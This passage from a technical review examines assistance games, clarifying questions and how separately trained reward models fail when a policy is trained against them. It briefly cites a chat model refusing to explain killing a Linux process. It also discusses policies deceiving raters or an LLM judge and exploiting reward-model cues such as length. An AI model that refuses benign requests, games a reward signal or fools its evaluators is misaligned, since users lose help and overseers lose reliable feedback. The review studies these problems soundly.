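where the policy receives the request $x$ but not $z$, and has to find out about $z$ from the user. In the painkiller example, conversations in which the policy asks about the illness and uses the answer score higher on average than those in which it recommends either dose at once. Training therefore favours the question. It stops doing so if the policy too often wastes the answer, so the score allows for the 0.7 threshold without anyone having to calculate it.

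A reward model trained separately from the policy can therefore give questions the right credit if it scores whole conversations in which a user takes part, but it can't do so from the request and the next reply alone. Wu and colleagues already used much of this design when they trained with simulated users, although they scored the conversations without training a separate reward model.

A small early study also supports Shah's distinction. In *Assistance with large language models*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022) trained a single GPT-3 model to answer clear questions directly, ask for clarification of vague ones, and then use that clarification. The model learned by imitation, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, from 12,311 clear questions with answers and 1,771 short dialogues in which people had clarified a vague question.

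On vague questions from AmbigQA, the model gave an accepted answer 16.1% of the time, compared with 14.0% for a version of GPT-3 that could only answer directly. On clear questions the two were about equal, at 24.2% and 24.4%. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the model answer vague questions without asking for clarification, its accuracy fell to 13.4%, so the clarifications seemed to help.

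The gain was small, partly because the model failed to query 44.6% of the vague questions. Training on equal numbers of clear and vague questions cut that share to 7.1%, but accuracy on vague questions fell to 13.1%, probably because the model had far fewer examples of correct answers. A second copy of GPT-3 simulated the user in these tests, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that it did so poorly. As a further step that fits the design above, they proposed training a reward model to rank whole interactions by how well the system found out what the person wanted and provided it.

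### An assistant that works out what to build

Laidlaw and colleagues make the most direct case for replacing RLHF with assistance games. They argue that under RLHF a policy can get good ratings by deceiving the raters, and that training on single replies discourages it from asking questions or hedging. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants rather than on a rating, so the policy gains nothing by deceiving them.

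Earlier experiments with assistance games used tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. A person has a house plan, one of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing it. The pair gains 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses 1 point for each mistake. The two cannot talk, so the assistant has to learn the plan from what the person does.

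PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, did badly at this. Early in training, most blocks that the assistant placed were wrong, and the clearest lesson in the rewards was to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore extended AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves and choosing the most promising. AlphaZero relies on knowing the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which house they want, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. For each simulated step, it estimates the reward as

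$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $h'$ is the history after the simulated actions, and $\hat p$ is the network's prediction of the plan. If the person starts a roof in the simulation, the prediction changes, so the search allows for what the assistant would learn.

This program keeps predicting the goal separate from choosing an action. Laidlaw and colleagues believed PPO had failed because it had to learn both at once from a noisy reward, so they separated the two tasks. Shah's argument rules out finishing one task before starting the other, but it still allows separate components that exchange information at every step.

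The table shows how the assistants did with a simulated person who imitated recorded human play.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then asked 16 people to build a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an experienced player, and with an experienced human player. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human player 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and the person removed one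 block, it removed the rest of the extra row.

These results show that a system can learn what someone wants during a task, even with an enormous number of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* includes no full RLHF system for comparison, so the results do not show that assistance games work better than RLHF. RLHF would have required raters to judge single moves, and it is hard to judge whether an assistant should have stepped left or up. The imitation-trained assistant was also a weak baseline. Its examples of good assistance came from nine recorded games, whereas AssistanceZero trained on many simulated games, each scored against the true plan.

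Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch an approach for chat systems. One language model would play a user who has a written description of a task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. That judge receives the context and scores the whole conversation, so it does the job of the reward model $r(z, \tau)$. Replacing RLHF in this way would remove single-turn comparisons, but training would still depend on a general evaluator. The protection against deception would also be weaker than in Minecraft, where a program checks every block against the plan, because the policy could still gain by fooling the judge even if it couldn't gain by fooling the user.

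### The need for an accurate model of the user

To learn from what people do, an assistant needs to know how people who want different things would behave. By Bayes' rule, its belief after the person takes action $a$ is

$$p(\theta \mid a) \propto p(\theta)\, \pi_H(a \mid \theta).$$

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls it a distinctive feature of assistance games that the update depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

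The painkiller example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that users without the illness never mention it, and that the assistant believes 95% of users with it would say so in their request. When a user says nothing, the assistant lowers its estimate of the chance of illness from 20% to $0.01/0.81$, or about 1.2%. Giving the standard dose at once then seems to be worth 0.86 and asking 0.79, so the assistant doesn't ask. If in fact only 10% of ill users mention their illness, the true chance is $0.18/0.98$, or about 18%. The standard dose is then worth −1.02, and asking would have been worth 0.62. The assistant chose wrongly because it had a false belief about how people write requests, even though it reasoned correctly from that belief.

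The Minecraft experiments give some idea of how hard it is to model people. A simulated person trained by PPO purely to maximise reward completed 99% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. One that only imitated recorded actions completed 41%, because small errors added up. One that combined imitation with planning completed 75%. Simulated people of this last kind produced the best assistants overall, and those trained purely to maximise reward produced the worst.

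Reward learning has a version of this problem too, since the Bradley-Terry model is a simple theory of how people choose. But it only has to predict choices between two replies, whereas an assistance game needs a model of everything a user might say or do. For chat systems, a language model usually plays the user, and it may give hints or unnatural answers, problems that affected the experiments on clarifying questions. The standard game also assumes that people know what they want, but Chan and colleagues point out that some people are still finding out.

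### The cost of planning

An ideal assistant would keep a probability for every possible $\theta$, update these probabilities after each action, and plan for everything it might learn later. This means solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. Only small problems of this kind can be solved exactly, which Shah identifies as the main difficulty in computing the ideal behaviour.

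Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, show how well efficient methods can do in a simple repeated assistance game. In each round the person has a $\theta$, which may differ from the last round's, and takes one action. The assistant sees the action but not $\theta$ and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Even with only ten values of $\theta$, ten actions for the person and ten for the assistant, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies.

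Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward over $T$ rounds with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\big).$$

Their algorithms achieve $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, with regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the pair earns at least 63% of the best possible total. The shortfall shrinks slowly, and cutting the bound on it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, regret grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, and the same cut takes about 100 times as many rounds.

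The 63% figure comes from treating the assistant's policy as a menu with one response for each thing the person might do. The person picks the item that suits them best, so a menu is worth the reward from its best item for the current $\theta$. Adding an item to a long menu never helps more than adding it to a shorter version of the same menu. Because of this property, known methods can efficiently find a menu worth at least 63% as much as the best one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and many practical problems may be easier.

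The guarantee also depends on the person following an algorithm. The person plans for both players and rarely changes the plan, while the assistant adapts quickly to each change. Real users don't behave this way. The assistant must also learn its reward after every round, whereas a chat system seldom learns how its advice turned out. On the other hand, a chat system and its user already share a language, while the players in this game have to work out from scratch what each action means. An ordinary conversation would be closer to a long interaction about a single unchanging goal, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave to future work.

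### Whether training produces an assistant

Shah still thinks AI systems should reason in the way the 2020 paper describes, but he doubts that the framework solves the problem if the most capable systems come from deep learning. Developers of such systems search for a network that behaves well on the training examples instead of writing its reasoning themselves, and many different networks would pass. One might keep track of what the user could want and ask when it matters. Another might have learned that questions about doses usually call for a question in return. Both would ask about the illness, but only the first would reliably ask when a new kind of request depended on a missing fact.

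AssistanceZero avoids part of this problem because its designers gave it an explicit prediction of the goal and a search that uses that prediction. But it didn't need the search after training. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant still built 27% of the house. Training with explicit planning had produced a network that behaved like an assistant without planning ahead step by step, and its behaviour on similar houses can't show how it would act in a very different task.

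How serious this doubt is depends on what the system is for. A developer who wants a chat system to ask better questions about ordinary requests can measure whether it does, so the network's internal reasoning matters little. The doubt is more serious for those who hope that a very capable system's uncertainty about what people want will keep it safe in untested situations.

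## How rankers trained on their own perform when a policy is trained against them

The formal argument against separating learning from action does not rule out a separately trained reward model, so how well such models work has to be tested by experiment. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the chosen reply the higher score. They hope that a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy.

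A reward model that predicts raters' choices well on held-out comparisons can still fail when a policy is trained against it. The policy may learn to write replies unlike any the raters compared, and the reward model may have learned surface cues that correlated with the raters' choices but didn't cause them. Each problem makes the other worse. Suppose the replies in the data run from 100 to 300 words, the longer ones are usually better because they are more complete, and the reward model has learned to add half a point for every 100 words. On held-out comparisons, this bonus changes the difference between two replies by at most 1 point, usually in the right direction. But a policy that learns to write 2,000-word replies gains 8.5 points over a 300-word reply, which could outweigh a large loss of quality.

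*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an experiment devised by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model labels comparisons in place of human raters. A smaller reward model learns from these labels, and a policy is trained against the smaller model. The smaller model's scores almost always go up, but after a while the gold scores stop rising with them. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduce the problem.

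### Retraining on fresh comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the reward models Anthropic trained for an early chat assistant became less reliable at high scores. The researchers suspected that the data contained too few high-scoring replies. So about once a week, they had crowdworkers compare replies from the latest policies, added the results to the old data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.

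They tested whether this helped by training two 52-billion-parameter policies on equal amounts of data. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of replies by early models. The second's learned from about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 of replies that an earlier reward model had helped select, and 15,000 of replies by policies trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The settings were otherwise the same, so the gain must have come from which replies the raters had compared.

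The final reward model, trained on all the data, was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the early models, 70% from the selected replies and 67% from the RLHF policies. This drop is weaker evidence that unfamiliar replies are a problem, because better replies are also harder to tell apart.

In another test, Bai and colleagues split an older dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the reward models. Both reward models scored the policy similarly for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, so the policy had begun to exploit quirks from one half of the data. The test can't detect errors that both halves share, such as a bias toward long replies.

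Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, called the wider problem "objective mismatch", a term from robotics and control, where the most accurate model of the world is not always the most useful one for planning. In RLHF, developers train the reward model to predict choices, train the policy to raise that model's score, and test the finished system on something else, such as exam questions or users' ratings. They expect success at each step to carry over to the next, but the mathematics does not guarantee it. As an example, Lambert and Calandra cite a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a computer program. Their position paper does not measure how large the mismatch is.

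### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly may be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy depends only on which of two replies scores higher, whereas training also depends on how much higher. The training algorithm makes replies that score above the policy's average more likely, and those below it less likely. If the replies that the policy tends to write all score about the same, the algorithm has little to work with. Reward variance measures this:

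$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x, y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's replies to request $x$.

In the painkiller example, a hypothetical reply D recommends ten times the standard dose. Both reward models below rank the replies correctly, in the order B, A, D, and use the full range from −1 to 1. One policy writes A and B equally often, and a weaker policy writes A and D equally often.

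| | Score of B | Score of A | Score of D | Variance, policy that writes A and B | Variance, policy that writes A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Reward model 2 | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

For the policy that writes A and B, reply B is 0.05 above the average under reward model 1 and 0.95 above it under reward model 2, so the push towards B is 19 times as strong at the start with reward model 2. For the weaker policy, which needs to stop recommending the tenfold dose, reward model 1 gives the stronger push by the same factor. More training doesn't fully make up for a small gap in reward, because the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy that writes A and B would end up writing B 73% of the time under reward model 1 and almost always under reward model 2.

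Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises the minimum time about tenfold. They also prove that a simplified policy can take any number of times longer to improve with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good reply a high score. This is an extreme case, and they stress that accuracy still matters because it makes a reward model harder to exploit.

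In their main experiment, they used a public reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on its judgements, varying how many of the comparisons used replies from Pythia, the small language model they were about to train as the policy. They also made a perfectly accurate but flattened version of the true reward by shrinking the gaps between scores. The table shows three of the five trained models and both versions of the true reward.

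| | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on replies from the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For about the first two passes through the requests, a learned reward model even did better than the true reward, but with longer training the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse. A benchmark made of other models' replies would have ranked the reward model in the top row last of the five, although it was the most accurate on the policy's own replies. Reward models that did well on the public dataset but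 badly on the policy's own replies were poor at training the policy.

After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from about half a dozen reward models, one of which was deliberately given low variance. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. Training with the highest-variance model always produced the largest gain in the training model's own score, but that model was too inaccurate for this to improve true reward much. The policies were small, and no people judged the results.

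### What benchmark scores predict

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N replies to a request and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so low variance in the scores does no harm and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 requests, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most requests, the reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four. The paper also had 113 reward models choose among 16 replies by Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the replies they selected.

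The benchmark was much less informative about policy training. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 against 17 reward models. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and training it directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, raised the average to 60.3. Reward models suited to the policy brought it to about the same level whether they scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. Benchmark scores could therefore help rule out a bad reward model but not identify the best one.

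Some of the top-scoring reward models, which had a different starting point from the policy, often failed to improve it at all. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same base model, yet reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did badly at training Tulu 3. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different requests. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model instead of reusing the trained model. They don't establish why a shared starting point matters so much, and they didn't test one possible reason, low reward variance.

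Ranker errors also do less harm under best-of-N sampling because it changes the policy's behaviour less. With 16 samples, no reply can become more than 16 times as likely as before, since the policy still has to generate it. Training with $\beta$ at 0.1 can multiply a reply's probability relative to one that scores 1 point lower by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Training can therefore turn a rare reply that wrongly gets a high score into the usual reply, while under best-of-N sampling it stays fairly rare.

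Other studies also found that benchmark accuracy poorly predicts training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models at the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *R-Align* (2026), two language-model judges with similar benchmark scores were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other's performance collapsed. The judge in the successful run came from the same model family as the policy, which fits the pattern in *RewardBench 2*, though two judges are too few to tell whether this explains the difference.

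Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which is part of the problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking errors don't hurt training and a few speed it up. Measures that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores for rankers that adapt to individual users track results in best-of-N sampling and policy training much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. A benchmark closer to the intended use may therefore narrow the gap between benchmark scores and results.

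### Cues that reward models pick up from their data

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for surface cues in two datasets of conversations. In both, users judged replies to their own requests. The method compares how well a reward model predicts a choice when it has trained on that comparison and when it hasn't:

$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training data}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out}).$$

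Memorisation is the increase in the probability a reward model gives the user's actual choice when that comparison is in its training data. If the probability is 0.9 with the comparison and 0.4 without it, memorisation is 0.5. To estimate this, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different parts of each dataset, so that each comparison was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. They then looked for features of the replies and the users that predicted memorisation.

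In PRISM, a dataset with replies from 21 chat models, the reward models had learned to recognise the styles of popular models and score them highly. When a user preferred a reply from an unpopular model, the reward models did much worse on held-out comparisons than on training comparisons. Similarly, they scored longer replies higher by default and memorised the exceptions. The most heavily memorised comparisons were often ones in which the user had chosen a very short reply, sometimes a single word.

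In the other dataset, the reward models did badly on held-out choices by users with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, so Verhoeven and colleagues regard the result as an artefact of data collection. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics. But because education and recruitment round overlap almost completely, the users may also have had different preferences, which would make this a case of hidden context.

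Even after training on them, the reward models predicted some comparisons only moderately well. These often came from politically charged conversations, in which the best reply may depend on the user's views. This would be expected if no single ranking fits all users. Memorisation was also highest where users had strong preferences, although an ideal reward model would memorise only close calls. In PRISM, this may be partly because the training objective used the strength of each preference, but the same pattern appeared in the other dataset, where the objective did not use preference strength.

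Verhoeven and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that reward models trained this way can't yet judge quality where it depends on context. A smaller check with a larger model gave the same pattern, but none of the tests included a description of the context. Pitis and colleagues had shown that training on reversals helps a reward model use such a description. The study also trained no policies, so it shows which cues a policy could exploit but not how much damage that would do.

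Developers can weaken such cues without involving the policy. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules to change the formatting, wordiness or tone of each chosen reply while keeping its content. If the reward model's preference shifts a lot, that comparison gets less weight in the next step of training. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues are a poor guide, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 41.3% to 50.0%, and of an 8-billion-parameter one from 49.8% to 54.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model no longer favoured the worse reply but still did no better than chance. Three widely used public reward models scored between 46.6% and 54.9%. The method worked only when the weights were updated throughout training. Calculating them once beforehand gave worse results than no correction.

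Small edits can also reverse a ranking. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), one edit adds a sentence to the worse reply saying that it is helpful and safe, and a warning to the better reply saying that it may mislead. Another has GPT-4o repeatedly replace the words that most affect the score with synonyms until the ranking flips. The added warning isn't entirely neutral, because a human rater might take it seriously. The synonym method searches for failures, so it shows that they exist but not how common they are in ordinary text. But policy training searches for high-scoring text, so it may find the same weak points.

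### Reusing general reward models

General reward models are still useful despite these faults. The suitable reward models in *RewardBench 2* learned from a fixed set of comparisons and weren't retrained as the policy changed, yet they raised Tulu 3's score by about six points. That figure somewhat overstates the gain, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, and choosing a checkpoint by its test results hides any later decline. But a developer can also test checkpoints and stop training early.

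*Rufus-Air* (2026) trained an open model against Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, on 75,815 requests from the dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. It used only the requests, not the old comparisons, and subtracted a penalty for length, the best-known surface cue. A checkpoint from this run was released. This shows that a team building a working system found a reused ranker worth having, but not that it did better than a ranker made for the policy would have.

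The case for a general reward model is strong for best-of-N sampling. It can rank replies from many policies, sampling doesn't change the policy, and benchmark scores are a fair guide to which reward model to pick. For policy training, reusing a reward model seems to work when it shares a starting point with the policy, the requests are similar, and training stops early.

### What training the two together would fix

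The clearest failure caused by training a ranker on its own is that it misjudges unfamiliar replies. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's replies addresses this problem directly, as the experiment at Anthropic showed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated retraining in the AlpacaFarm simulator. Over-optimisation became less severe from round to round, but the gains also shrank. A policy that had already learned to exploit an early reward model often failed to recover unless training restarted from the original model.

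Low reward variance and a mismatched starting point also come from training the reward model on its own, since both depend on which policy it will be used to train. A developer can correct them without continuous joint training by building the reward model from the same starting point as the policy and checking how much its scores vary across that policy's replies.

Retraining on fresh comparisons can correct a reward model's preference for surface cues such as length, but if raters share that preference, retraining will reinforce it. For example, if a policy starts writing 2,000-word replies and raters dislike them, the new comparisons will teach the reward model that longer isn't always better. Some methods update the reward model without new human judgements at every step. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such method, APO, in which the reward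 model and the policy train against each other. This can keep the reward model up to date with the policy's replies, but it adds no information about what people want.

A ranker can also be tied too closely to the policy. *Co-RL* (2026) examined methods in which a language model rewards itself on mathematics problems, for example by treating its own most common answer as correct. Common wrong answers became more common as training went on. When two different models supplied each other's rewards, both finished about 22 percentage points higher on a standard mathematics test than when each treated its own most common answer as correct. Mathematics has definite answers, so the result may not carry over fully to preferences, but it suggests that a ranker should keep up with changes in the policy's replies without depending on the policy's judgement.

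There can also be too few useful comparisons for retraining. In the painkiller example, training on users' votes produced a policy that gave the standard dose 97% of the time. Two replies sampled from that policy would recommend different doses only about 6% of the time, so most new comparisons would provide no information about the cautious dose. Bai and colleagues worried about this loss of variety and collected replies from several versions of their policy at once.

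A reward model retrained every week on users' votes would keep ranking the more dangerous reply first, even with plenty of varied replies, because users vote for it more often. To change that, developers would have to collect different information, such as whether the user is ill or how much harm the dose did.
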